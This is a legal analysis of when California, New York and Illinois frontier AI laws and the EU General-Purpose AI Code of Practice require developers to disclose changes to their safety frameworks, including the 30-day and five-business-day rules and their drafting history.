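# When the law requires frontier AI developers to disclose changes to their safety frameworks

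## Safety frameworks, the rules that require them, and the dates that matter when one changes

A safety framework is an AI developer's written plan for assessing and limiting the most serious risks from its models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require the largest developers to write and publish one, which the laws call a "frontier AI framework". In the European Union, a voluntary code of practice provides for a similar document called a "Safety and Security Framework". Developers sometimes revise these documents, and the three state laws and the EU code each have a rule on disclosing the revisions.

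The core of a safety framework is a set of thresholds and the safeguards attached to them. A threshold is a level of capability at which a model could contribute to a catastrophe, and a safeguard is what the developer commits to do once a model reaches that level. For example, a developer might promise not to release a model that can guide someone with an undergraduate's knowledge of biology through making a dangerous pathogen until a filter blocks such requests and outside testers have tried and failed to bypass it. A later version could loosen this commitment by raising the threshold so that only help useful to a trained virologist counts, or by keeping the threshold and dropping the outside testers.

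California's list of what a framework must cover is in section 22757.12 of the California Business and Professions Code, and it has ten items. Besides thresholds and safeguards they include:

- the review that precedes a decision to deploy a model or to use it extensively inside the company
- the use of third parties to assess risks and safeguards
- the security of unreleased model weights, the numerical parameters that make up a trained model
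- the response to critical safety incidents
- the risks of internal use, among them a model that gets round the company's oversight
- the way the developer revisits the framework, with any criteria that trigger an update

Section 1421 of the New York General Business Law, *Transparency requirements*, lists the same ten items. Its wording is a little more demanding, since a developer must describe "in detail" how it "handles" each item, while in California it must describe how it "approaches" them. Neither statute sets thresholds, so each developer chooses its own.

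That choice then binds the developer, because both statutes require it to "write, implement, comply with" and publish its framework. In the example, a company that releases the model without outside testing breaches this duty while the old wording is in force, but the same release complies with the framework once the new wording takes effect. The date the new wording takes effect can therefore decide whether a release is lawful, and outsiders can judge this only if they know which text was in force at the time.

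### The four instruments

The three state laws use the same test for who must have a framework. A frontier model is a foundation model (a broadly trained model that can serve many purposes) trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. That total includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning, so a model can cross the threshold after its first training run, as the law firm Cooley notes in *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026). A frontier developer is anyone who has trained, or begun to train, such a model. A **large frontier developer** is one whose gross revenue, combined with that of its affiliates, exceeded $500 million in the preceding calendar year.

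Only large frontier developers must have a framework. Other frontier developers must still publish a transparency report, a shorter document about a single model, before or when they deploy it. Affiliates' revenue counts in deciding whether a developer is large, so a small laboratory in a high-revenue group must have a framework, while an independent company with an equally powerful model and modest revenue does not need one.

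The laws also address similar harms. A "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, or escaping the control of its developer or user.

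Governor Gavin Newsom signed **California's SB 53**, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on 29 September 2025. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, it was the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety and transparency of frontier AI. It has applied since 1 January 2026, and as of December 2026 it is the only one of the three state laws whose framework duty already binds developers.

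Older descriptions of **New York's RAISE Act** (Responsible AI Safety and Education Act) can mislead because the law has since been amended. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the original in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would amend it, and she signed the amended version, S.8828, on 27 March 2026. According to Cooley, the original required a "safety and security protocol" and a yearly independent audit, and it prohibited deploying a model that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The amended law omits all three provisions, takes its framework duty from California's law, and applies from 1 January 2027 to models developed, deployed or operated wholly or partly in New York.

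New York has opened a portal through which large frontier developers, including OpenAI and Anthropic, must register by 1 January, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The amended Act also gives a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services broad power to make rules, which could later affect the timing of disclosure. The office may consider additional publication requirements. California's law has no comparable grant of power, so only the legislature could change its disclosure rules.

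**Illinois's SB 315**, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, follows the same template. The General Assembly sent it to the governor on 26 June 2026. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and short summaries often give only that date. But the duty to publish a framework begins on 1 January 2028, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine explains in *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The law also requires a yearly independent audit, which California's and New York's frontier laws do not. The audit requirement starts on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a developer first qualifies, whichever is later.

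**The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice** is a voluntary way for providers to show that they meet their duties under Article 55 of the EU's AI Act, which is binding law. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, roughly the most capable models and those with the widest effects. A provider may sign the Code and follow its measures, or satisfy the Act by other appropriate means. Providers that have not signed are still subject to Article 55, but not to the Code's deadlines for reporting a framework change. The Code's framework provisions are in its Safety and Security chapter. Whether that chapter applies depends on the model, with no revenue test like the American one.

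The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), on the EU Artificial Intelligence Act website, gives three key dates for the European rules. The duties for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025 for models released from that day. Providers of older models have until 2 August 2027 to comply. The Commission could not enforce the duties in the first year, but since 2 August 2026 it has been able to request information, demand access to a model or order a recall. It acts through its AI Office, which also receives signatories' frameworks.

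### Whether these dates still hold

The state laws that set these dates have faced political opposition for a year, but no federal statute had displaced the dates by early December 2026. Executive Order 14365, signed by President Trump on 11 December 2025, directed the attorney general to form a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. The White House published a legislative framework in March 2026, and in July the Federal Trade Commission sought comment on a policy statement under which federal law would override some state AI rules. None of these main attempts is a statute, as Broadband Breakfast noted on 29 November in *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). On 2 December, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) still described the states as acting without comprehensive federal legislation.

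A bill in Congress could change this. Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It uses the same threshold of 10^26 operations as the state laws, and its original text would bar states from placing "new substantive obligations" on developers in risk transparency, third-party auditing and incident reporting. On 19 November, Trahan released an outline of changes that would preserve state laws more protective than the bill, but she had not released the full text, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes when Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) published their *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, and Trahan may go ahead without him. If Congress passed the revised bill, whether a state rule on framework changes survived would depend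 on how it compared with the federal one.

The most serious threat in the courts is a challenge by SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, to another law, California's AB 2013, which requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. The company argues that forced disclosure violates the First Amendment. The trial court refused to suspend the law, and SpaceXAI appealed. In July 2026, Transformer reported in *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* that legal experts feared a broad ruling for the company could also undermine SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315. An order limited to AB 2013 would not change the frontier laws' dates. A broad First Amendment ruling would give developers grounds to challenge the framework requirement itself, most directly in California, because Ninth Circuit decisions do not bind courts in New York or Illinois.

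As far as the record shows, the states have not changed the dates. New York's official text still gave 1 January 2027 as the start date in late October 2026, and the National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* (2026) gave the same date after mid-November. The evidence for California is somewhat older. The legal database Counsel Stack (2025) lists only the 2025 enactment in the section's history, so a later amendment is possible. In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, which create a scheme for independent AI audits and a register of auditors. CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments* presented SB 53 as an existing law alongside them.

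California may change which developers SB 53 covers before it changes anything else in the law. By 1 January 2027, and every year after that, the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update definitions such as "frontier model", according to the provision reproduced in its *Transparency in Frontier AI Act*. The recommendations take effect only if the legislature adopts them.

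### The four dates of a change

A framework change usually happens in stages. Suppose the developer in the earlier example decides to drop its outside testers and rely on its own staff. The table shows the four dates that matter, using invented days.

| Date | What happens | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal approval | The people who have authority over the framework adopt the new text | 1 March |
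| Notice to an authority | The company tells a regulator of the change | 5 March |
| Effective date | The company begins to act under the new text | 8 March |
| Publication | The company puts the new text on its website | 29 March |

The order can vary. A company might approve a change and act on it the same day, or publish a new text months before following it.

**Prior notice** means telling the public or an authority about a change before its effective date, and **later disclosure** means telling them afterwards. A single change can involve both, depending on the audience. In the example, the regulator has three days' prior notice, while the public learns of the change 21 days after it took effect. During those 21 days, which are the interval, the company could release a model without outside testing while still promising such testing on its website. If the company published on 8 March,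 there would be no interval, but the public would still have no time to object before the change took effect.

Whether disclosure comes before or after a change matters most when a developer loosens a safeguard. With prior notice, a regulator, a customer or a worried employee can object while the old safeguard is still in place. If they learn of the change later, they can press the company to reverse it, but the company may already have released a model under the weaker rule. However, a company that wants to tighten its framework after an incident should not have to wait out a notice period. A rule could avoid this delay by requiring advance notice only for changes that loosen safeguards.

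The same deadline can lead to disclosure before or after a change takes effect. If a rule gives a developer five days from internal approval to inform a regulator, a company that meets the deadline but waits two weeks to act on the change will have given prior notice. A company that acts at once may disclose the change only afterwards and still meet the deadline. The timing of disclosure therefore depends largely on when the period starts and whether the rule lets the change take effect before it is disclosed. The state laws allow 30 days to publish a "material modification", a phrase they do not define. The EU Code allows five business days after confirmation, which means the completion of the approvals required by the developer's own governance procedures.

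None of the four instruments contains a general duty to give notice before a change to a safety framework takes effect. The nearest provision, in the EU Code, concerns the approval of a framework before a model goes on the market. The remaining question is what a developer may do between the change and its disclosure.

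## The 30-day publication rule in California, New York and Illinois

Each of the three state laws covers changes to a framework in a single sentence, in nearly the same words. Under section 22757.12(b)(2) of the California Business and Professions Code, a large frontier developer that "makes a material modification" to its framework must publish the modified framework and a justification for the change "within 30 days". This deadline applies to publication, and nothing in the section restricts when the modification may take effect.

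### California's wording

The duty arises when a developer "makes" a material modification, so a draft under discussion does not trigger it. Minor edits don't either, though the law does not define "material". The law defines a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols", according to *SB 53* (2025), the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 11 September 2025. A modification is therefore a change to a document, and a company most naturally makes it when the people with authority over the framework adopt the new text.

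A company could argue that the 30 days start later, when the new text takes effect. Suppose it adopts a text on 1 March that takes effect on 1 June. If the modification was made on adoption, the company must publish by 31 March, which gives the public two months' notice. If it was made only when the text took effect, the company has until 1 July. The adoption date fits the wording better and is safer for the company, but the statute is not explicit on this point.

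The developer must publish the whole modified framework, not just a list of changes. It may redact what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. The developer must publish the framework clearly and conspicuously for the public, but the 30-day rule does not require it to send the new text to the attorney general or any other authority.

"Within 30 days" has no stated starting event, unlike other deadlines in the same law. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days of discovering it, for example. The only event in the sentence on frameworks is the modification itself, so the 30 days naturally run from when it is made. They cannot sensibly run from publication, because then no company could ever be late.

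The law lets a developer publish a modified framework before acting on it, on the same day or afterwards, as long as it meets the 30-day deadline. The company in the earlier example approved its change on 1 March, acted on it from 8 March and published it on 29 March. It complied whether the 30 days ran from approval (ending on 31 March) or from the effective date (ending on 7 April). The rule on transparency reports is stricter. A developer must publish that report "before, or concurrently with" deploying a new or substantially modified model, so deploying without one is a breach from the first day. The legislature could have used the same phrase to delay framework changes until they were disclosed, but the sentence on frameworks does not include it.

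The rule is harder to apply when a company reverses a change before publishing it. Suppose a company loosens a safeguard on 1 March and restores it on 20 March. By 31 March, its current framework again matches the one on its website. Read literally, the law still requires the company to publish the loosened text and explain it, because the duty applies to each material modification and requires a justification for "that modification".

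### New York and Illinois

New York's rule, in *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1421*, matches California's word for word except that it spells out "thirty", so it also doesn't specify what event starts the 30 days. New York amended its law in 2026 to bring it closer to California's, as the title of Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California Law* indicates.

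Summaries of the New York rule do not clarify what event starts the 30-day period. The New York State Senate's *Landmark AI Safety Bill Signed Into Law* says developers must publish a justification for "any changes within 30 days", omitting both the starting event and the word "material". The Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act* includes "material" but also omits the starting event.

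The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which predates the signed Act, requires the developer to publish the modified framework "on its website". California and New York mention the website only in the general duty to publish a framework. The Illinois addition does not affect timing. It rules out publication somewhere obscure, though the words "clearly and conspicuously" would probably rule that out anyway.

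The Illinois bill names a starting event for a different 30-day period in the same section. A developer must publish a summary of its yearly audit "no later than 30 days after receiving the audit report". The rule on framework changes is less exact. The most likely explanation is that the drafters copied that rule from California's law and wrote the audit rule themselves, since California's law has no audit requirement.

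It is slightly unclear when the Illinois rule begins. The duty to have a framework starts on 1 January 2028, but the subsection on modifications has no date of its own, and the law as a whole takes effect a year earlier. A developer that already has documented protocols in 2027 has a "frontier AI framework" under the bill's definition. On a literal reading, it would have to publish material modifications from 1 January 2027. The more natural reading is that the rule on modifications also starts in 2028, with the duty to have a framework. The difference has little practical effect, because any developer large enough for the Illinois law to apply is also large enough for California's, which already requires the same publication.

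### Which version binds before publication

For up to 30 days after a company changes its framework, the version it has adopted can differ from the version on its website, so the duty to comply with the framework and the duty to publish it can apply to different texts. In the earlier example, whether the company can lawfully release a model without outside testing depends on which version it must follow.

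The wording favours treating the adopted text as the framework. All three laws define a framework as a set of documented protocols, and the definition does not mention publication. The 30-day sentence also uses the phrase "the modified frontier AI framework" for an unpublished document, so a text can be the company's framework before it goes online. The general duty lists "write", "implement", "comply with" and "publish" as separate obligations, none of which depends on another. On this reading, the 30-day rule is a limited exception to the duty to keep the current framework on the website.

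The definition covers only "documented" protocols, so a manager who simply tells staff to skip outside testing has not modified the framework. The company is then in breach of the existing text, which still binds it under either reading.

The argument for the posted text starts from the same list of verbs, which share a single object, "a frontier AI framework". That suggests one document that the public can read and the company follows. If a company follows a new version it hasn't posted while its website still shows the old one, neither document meets all four obligations.

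Some of the law's supporters described publication as coming before compliance. Bloomberg Law's *California Lawmakers Beef Up AI Safety Bill Over Tech Opposition* (2025) quotes Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chaired the Assembly committee that considered SB 53, as saying that developers would be making their protocols public, "and then they will have to follow them". A letter from the bill's sponsors, reproduced in the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), described a requirement to "write, publish, and follow" protocols. But both statements concern the basic duty to have a protocol and don't address the weeks after a change, so they are weak evidence on this point.

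New York's legislative findings give the argument from purpose some further support. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), the bill that became the amended RAISE Act, declares that mandatory disclosures are needed to provide "timely and accurate information" to the government and the public. A superseded framework on a company's website does not accurately describe how the company manages risk. However, the bill allows thirty days to publish a modification, so its drafters evidently accepted some delay.

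A large developer may not make a materially false or misleading statement about its compliance with its framework. This limits what a company can say during the interval, but it does not determine which version of the framework the company must follow. If the company in the example told a customer on 15 March that it follows the framework on its website, the statement would be false under either reading. Leaving the old page up is less clearly a violation, because the company could point to the 30 days the law allows and to an exception for statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances.

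The adopted text is more likely to bind a company than the published one. To hold otherwise, a court would have to read in a condition the legislatures did not write, that a modification takes effect only on publication. The argument from purpose is still serious, especially where a company has loosened a safeguard and relied on the change before outsiders could know about it. A cautious company can avoid the question by following the stricter of the two texts until it publishes the new one.

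Even if a company must follow the framework it has posted, the public would get no notice before a change takes effect, because the company could post a new framework and act on it immediately.

The reading that favours the adopted text also creates a problem of proof, because a company accused of breaking its published framework could produce a revised text and claim to have adopted it before the release in question. None of the three current laws requires a developer to keep a dated record of revisions that would show which text was in force on a given day. California's failed 2024 bill, SB 1047, and the original RAISE Act would each have made developers retain an unredacted copy of their protocol, "including records and dates of any updates or revisions", for as long as a model remained in use plus five years.

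Illinois may partly make up for this through its yearly audit, which covers compliance with the whole section. The auditor must have access to all materials reasonably necessary for the work, and the report must describe and explain any material deviations from the section's requirements. An auditor who finds that a company released a model under an unposted version of its framework will have to decide which version to measure the release against. The audit could produce the first published answer to that question, though it would not bind a court.

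A developer can also settle the matter in its own framework, which must describe how it approaches "revisiting and updating" the document. If the framework says that a change takes effect only on publication, or two weeks afterwards, the developer is legally bound by that provision because it must comply with its framework. It could later remove the provision, but only by following the provision's own terms. No state law requires a developer to include such a provision.

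### How the rule took shape

The 30-day period first appears in SB 1047, the 2024 bill by Senator Scott Wiener, who later wrote SB 53. SB 1047 and the original RAISE Act used the term "safety and security protocol" for what the current laws call a framework. Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 for reasons unrelated to the 30-day rule, mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of how people used them. The table compares the successive versions.

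| Text | What the developer must do after a change | Deadline |
|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, June 2024 | Send a copy to a proposed state regulator after any modification | 10 business days |
| SB 1047, as passed in August 2024 | Publish the text and send it to the attorney general after a material modification | 30 days "of the modification" |
| Original RAISE Act, 2025 | Publish the text and send it to two state authorities after a material modification | None stated |
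| SB 53, July 2025 | Publish the text and a justification after a material modification | 30 days, with no starting event |
| SB 53 as enacted, the amended RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 | Publish the text and a justification after a material modification | 30 days, with no starting event |

The June 2024 version had a stricter deadline but required no disclosure to the public. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) describes a duty to give the protocol to a new Frontier Model Division when the developer first created it, and again "within 10 business days of any modifications". The division would have learned of even minor changes within about two weeks, but also only after they were made, and the analysis mentions no power to delay or block them.

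By the end of August, the text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) that passed both houses required the developer to publish a redacted copy as well as send one to the attorney general. The duty now covered only material modifications, and the deadline had grown to 30 days "of the modification". This wording is the clearest evidence that the current laws count from the modification, because SB 53 has the same author and the same number of days. SB 53 drops the phrase "of the modification", but its sentence has no other event to count from, and no analysis of SB 53 suggests that the omission was meant to change the starting point.

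SB 1047 would also have made it easier to tell which version was binding. Besides the dated record of revisions, it required the protocol to describe in detail "the procedure by which the safety and security protocol may be modified". It also required the developer to ensure that staff implemented the protocol "as written". That phrase refers to the written text, published or not, which supports the view that an adopted change would have bound the company at once. SB 53 kept only a looser version of the requirement to describe the modification procedure.

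By July 2025, SB 53 already contained the 30-day rule in nearly its current wording. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, reproduces the rule with "protocol" in place of "frontier AI framework". Unlike SB 1047, this version required developers to justify the change and did not require them to send a copy to the attorney general.

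At that stage the bill required a developer to "write, implement, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its protocol. By the time of the committee's September analysis, the words "comply with" and the yearly review had been added, but the 30-day sentence had not changed. The drafters therefore settled the publication deadline before they wrote an express duty to comply, and apparently did not revisit it afterwards. This may be why the law has no rule for the period when the adopted and posted texts differ. The duty to "implement" the protocol already raised a similar question in July, but the new words made it more pressing.

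The committee amendments described in the July analysis also sorted violations into tiers. The lowest tier was for unknowing violations that endangered nobody, and the committee gave "the late publication of a required report" as an example. A developer in that tier would have had 30 days after a notice from the attorney general to correct the violation before any penalty. The Senate's floor analysis of the September text describes a single maximum penalty of $1 million per violation, with the amount depending on severity, and does not mention a correction period.

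### The original RAISE Act

Part of New York's original rule came closer to prior notice than anything in the current state laws. *New York A6453 (RAISE Act)* (2025), an entry in AGORA's database of AI laws, contains the full text of the Assembly bill, the companion of S6953-B. Section 1421(3) required a yearly review of the protocol. A developer that made any material modification had to publish the protocol "in the same manner as required pursuant to paragraph (c)" of the section's first subdivision.

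Paragraph (c) required the developer to publish a redacted copy conspicuously and to send the same copy to the attorney general and the state's Division of Homeland Security and Emergency Services. It set no deadline in days. The only timing requirement was in the opening of the first subdivision, which required developers to meet all of its obligations "before deploying a frontier model".

Section 1421(3) probably did not carry those words over to modifications. "Manner" usually refers to how someone does a thing, and the section cross-referenced only paragraph (c), without the opening words. A summary in the National Law Review also describes the rule as a duty to publish the changed protocol conspicuously, and gives no deadline. On this reading, a developer that changed the protocol for a model already in use had to publish the change but had no fixed deadline.

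For a new model, the first subdivision probably applied directly. Before each deployment, the developer had to implement a written protocol and publish a copy of it. The natural reading is that a company that changed its protocol had to publish the new version before deploying a model under it. The bill defined "deploy" to include the company's own use of a model for anything other than training, evaluation or legal compliance. The public would therefore have seen a loosened safeguard before the company relied on it to deploy a model. However, the bill did not require notice before the change took effect, so the company could have adopted it earlier without telling anyone.

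The amended Act removed this protection. IAPP's *Hochul enacts New York's AI safety and transparency bill*, from an association of privacy professionals, notes that developers must still publish safety plans but no longer have to do so before releasing models. The replacement bill already contained the thirty-day sentence when its sponsor introduced it on 8 January 2026. That sentence gave New York a definite deadline for changes that affect existing models. Developers no longer have to send state authorities a copy automatically, though the new office could restore that requirement through its rulemaking power.

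### Whether anyone proposed prior notice, and why the period is 30 days

None of the bill texts and analyses discussed here proposes a general duty to give notice before a framework change takes effect. The record is less complete for the first half of 2025. SB 53 dates from 7 January, and the Senate had amended it twice by the end of March, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025). An early draft could have contained a different rule, but the July analysis does not mention one.

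The documents also give no reason for choosing 30 days, or for moving from 10 business days to 30 during the summer of 2024. The same Assembly committee did discuss other deadlines. In July 2025 it compared SB 53's 15 days for reporting a safety incident with the 72 hours in the original RAISE Act and asked whether an effective response required faster reporting. It then added a 24-hour rule for imminent threats. The committee also explained that transparency reports were meant to provide "upfront disclosures" about a model's risks, but it did not ask whether the public needed to know of a framework change before a company acted on it. The Senate's floor analysis omits the 30-day rule from its list of nine things the bill does.

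The drafters seem to have used 30 days as a standard period for paperwork, which may be why they chose it for framework changes, though no document confirms that reason. SB 1047 also gave developers 30 days after a model's first commercial or public use to submit a statement of compliance. The July version of SB 53 allowed 30 days to send an audit summary to the attorney general and 30 days to correct a minor violation.

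## The EU Code's rule of internal approval followed by notice to the AI Office

The EU Code's five-day deadline for disclosing a framework change is more exact than the state laws' 30-day deadline because it runs from a stated event, the company's confirmation of the update. But the company discloses the change to the AI Office rather than to the public, who may learn of it much later or never.

The Safety and Security chapter of the *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models*, by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues, sets out these rules. The only official version is in English, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*. Lawyers therefore cannot settle doubts about its wording by comparing translations, as they often do with EU legislation.

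### From an update to the AI Office

Measure 1.3 requires signatories to update their framework "as appropriate" and keep it "at least state-of-the-art". Updates will often follow a framework assessment, in which the company checks whether the framework still suits its models and whether staff have followed it. A signatory must carry out an assessment every 12 months after placing a model on the market, or sooner if it has reasonable grounds to think that something has materially undermined the framework, such as a serious incident or a safeguard that has stopped working well. It must then make any update the assessment calls for "without undue delay", but the measure sets no fixed number of days.

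Measure 1.3 requires each update to have a changelog with a version number and the date of the change. The state laws require no such dated record, which would make it harder for a company to claim that it had adopted a new text before a disputed release. However, the Code does not define the "date of change", so a company that approves a new text on 1 March and starts following it on 8 March could enter either date.

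Each company decides which approvals an update needs to be confirmed, but Measure 1.1 requires its framework to describe how it will determine that an update is confirmed. One company might require only the chief executive's signature, while another might also require a vote by a board committee. The more approvals a company requires, the later the AI Office hears of the change.

Even if approval is slow, the company must follow the old version of its framework until it confirms an update. Measure 1.2 requires signatories to implement the measures in their framework, and the old version is still the framework until then. If the company in the earlier example stopped using outside testers while a board committee was still considering the change, it would be departing from its framework and would have to record the departure, and the reasons for it, in its next assessment. But Measure 1.4 covers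 only the framework and its updates, so it does not require the company to send that assessment to the AI Office.

Measure 1.4 requires the company to give the AI Office unredacted access to the update after it is confirmed. If the company in the example approved its change on Monday 1 March 2027, its deadline would be Monday 8 March. It could drop its testers on 1 March, tell the AI Office a week later, and still meet the deadline. Measures 1.3 and 1.4 do not suspend an update while the AI Office reads it or give the Office a role in approving it.

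The Code allows a signatory to give earlier notice but does not require it. For example, a signatory's framework could require staff to send a proposed change to the AI Office ten days before final approval.

### What the public learns

Measure 10.2 requires signatories to publish a summary of their framework and its updates only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks, and it sets no deadline. A signatory may leave out details that would weaken its safeguards or reveal sensitive commercial information. It does not have to publish a framework summary if all its models are at least about as safe as a model that meets the Code's criteria for a safe reference.

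The Code does not specify who decides whether publication is necessary, so in practice the signatory makes the first judgement. Arguably, necessary publication must also be prompt, because a recital on interpretation calls for every measure to be read in light of the aim of assessing and mitigating systemic risks, and a late summary may not help with either. This argument is strongest where outsiders could act on the information, such as business customers who chose a model because outside testers checked it. Even then, it does not establish a deadline for publication.

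Even a summary published promptly might not reveal a change. A company might summarise its policy as "we test our models for dangerous biological capabilities before release", which would still be true after it stopped using outside testers. The state laws require companies to publish the whole modified framework, subject to redactions, so a reader could compare the old and new texts.

The public cannot count on learning of a change from the AI Office either. Under another recital, the AI Office handles information from signatories in line with Article 78 of the AI Act, which protects confidential information.

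European readers may instead learn of a change through California's 30-day rule, if the signatory is also a large frontier developer under California law. The California disclosure would reveal the European change only if the company uses one framework for both jurisdictions or makes the same change in both documents.

### The two-week deadline before a launch

The nearest thing to prior notice in the Code is Measure 1.1, which requires a signatory to have confirmed its framework at least two weeks before placing a model on the market. The signatory must also have confirmed it within four weeks of notifying the Commission, under Article 52(1) of the AI Act, that the model meets the test for systemic risk. The Act presumes that a model has the high-impact capabilities that meet this test if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, a tenth of the American threshold.

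A company must confirm its framework at least two weeks before launching a model, and then has five business days to give the AI Office access to it. For a launch planned for Monday 15 March 2027, the company must confirm the framework by Monday 1 March and give access by Monday 8 March. The AI Office then has at least seven days with the framework before the launch, or slightly fewer if a public holiday extends the five business days.

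The four-week deadline for a company's first framework can give the AI Office much more time with the document before launch. If the same company had notified the Commission of its model on 1 September 2026, while still training it, it would have had to confirm the framework by 29 September and provide access by 6 October. The AI Office would have had the framework for about five months before the launch.

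In a week, the AI Office can read a framework, compare its thresholds with an earlier version and send the company questions. It may not be able to judge the launch itself, because the model's risk assessment is in the Model Report, which is due only by the time the model goes on the market. The company also does not have to wait for answers or change its plans.

The Code does not directly specify whether the two-week deadline covers updates or only the first framework, and the deadline's usefulness for framework changes depends on which it is.

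The chapter's structure favours the narrower reading. The two-week deadline is in the measure on creating the framework, and the separate measure on updates has no such deadline. The drafters also mentioned updates expressly where they meant to include them. Measure 1.4 covers the framework "and updates thereof", and the glossary's definition of "confirmed" has a similar phrase, but the deadline refers only to "the Framework". On a literal reading, a company that confirmed its framework a year ago has already met the deadline for its next model, even if it revises the text the day before launch.

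The argument for including updates starts with the words "the model". A framework covers all of a signatory's models, yet the deadline is tied to each model's launch, which suggests that the drafters wanted a settled framework before every launch. If updates were excluded, the deadline would have no effect on a company that already had a framework. A company could also confirm a strict text two weeks before its first launch and replace it with a looser one a few days later. The recital on interpretation calls for a "purposive" reading focused on managing systemic risk, which weighs against making the deadline so easy to avoid.

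A compromise would apply the deadline to the version of the framework that a company relies on for a launch. The company could then change its rules for models already on the market at any time, but it would have to confirm a change affecting a new model two weeks before releasing that model. This would give the deadline a purpose without delaying every update, but it requires adding words that are not in Measure 1.1.

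The narrower reading fits the text better, and a company that relied on it would have a good defence. This reading has significant consequences when a company loosens its framework just before a launch. If the company launching on 15 March confirmed a looser framework on Friday 12 March, it would have until Friday 19 March to tell the AI Office, four days after the model went on sale. Under the broader reading or the compromise, it would have to postpone the launch or keep the old framework.

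Even on the broadest reading, the deadline applies only when a model goes on the market, so it would not cover many changes. A signatory could loosen its rules for using an unreleased model inside the company, or for a model that customers already use, without waiting two weeks.

The AI Office could settle whether the two-week deadline covers updates, because the chapter's recitals require signatories to interpret the chapter in accordance with the Office's guidance on the AI Act. The Office does not appear to have issued guidance on this question. It also chairs a Signatory Taskforce that works towards consistent application of the Code. CADE's *EU GPAI taskforce discusses systemic risks and copyright transparency* describes the taskforce's fourth meeting, on 17 July 2026, at which the Office discussed how information about the real-world use of models could support monitoring after release.

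### Changes to a model

The Code is stricter when a company changes a model than when it changes its framework. Under Measure 7.6, a signatory must update its Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined its case that the model's risks are acceptable. If the cause is a deliberate change to the model, the signatory must complete the full risk assessment and update the report before making the changed model available on the market.

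This rule can apply to some framework changes. The glossary treats a model with changed safeguards as a different version of the same model. If a company loosened its framework and then removed a released model's filter for dangerous biology questions, it would arguably be deliberately changing that model. If the filter was important to the case for the model's safety, the company would have to reassess the risks before customers could use the unfiltered version.

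Dropping outside testers, by contrast, would not change the released model. The company might have to update its Model Report if its case for the model's safety relied on continued outside testing, but the requirement to finish the work before the change would not apply.

Under Measure 7.7, the company must give the AI Office access to an updated Model Report within five business days of confirming the update, the same period as for a framework. Measure 7.6 does not require notice to the AI Office before the changed model is available. If the company confirmed the update on Tuesday 9 March and removed the filter on Wednesday 10 March, it would have until Tuesday 16 March to provide access, six days after customers could first use the unfiltered model.

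A signatory may delay a new or updated Model Report by up to 15 business days if the AI Office considers the signatory to be acting in good faith. The signatory must still send an interim report without delay, covering its reasons for proceeding and any material changes to the wider risk landscape. Measure 1.4 has no similar extension for frameworks.

The AI Office may still learn of a last-minute framework change from the Model Report before it receives the framework notice. By launch, a signatory must justify in detail why the model's risks are acceptable, even if it submits only an interim report. If the company launching on 15 March had raised a risk threshold on 12 March, an honest justification would have to rely on the new threshold. The AI Office could therefore discover the change at launch, even if it did not receive the new framework until 19 March. It would be less likely to notice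 a change that did not affect the justification.

The Model Report that a signatory gives the AI Office must also describe, at a high level, how the company intends to develop the model over the next six months and any "new or materially updated" safeguards it intends to introduce for future versions and more advanced models. For its most capable models, a signatory must generally provide an updated report at least every six months. These reports could alert the AI Office that a company plans to replace one safeguard with another. It is less clear that a company must mention a safeguard it plans to remove without replacing, and the recitals treat information about future developments as subject to change.

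### How the deadlines changed during drafting

The drafters published three drafts before the final Code, on 14 November 2024, 19 December 2024 and 11 March 2025, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Second and Third drafts of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). The December draft, published as the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024), already contained the five-day rule for framework updates, but the deadlines around it later changed considerably.

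| Subject | Second draft, December 2024 | Final chapter, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| First framework | Ready to implement before the final training run | Confirmed within four weeks of notifying the Commission of the model, and at least two weeks before launch |
| Notice of an updated framework to the AI Office | Within five business days of confirmation | Within five business days of confirmation |
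| Assessment of the framework's adequacy | At least every six months, with access for the AI Office within five business days | At least every 12 months, with no duty under Measure 1.4 to send it |
| Publication of an updated framework | Within 15 working days of sending it to the AI Office | A summary where necessary, with no deadline |
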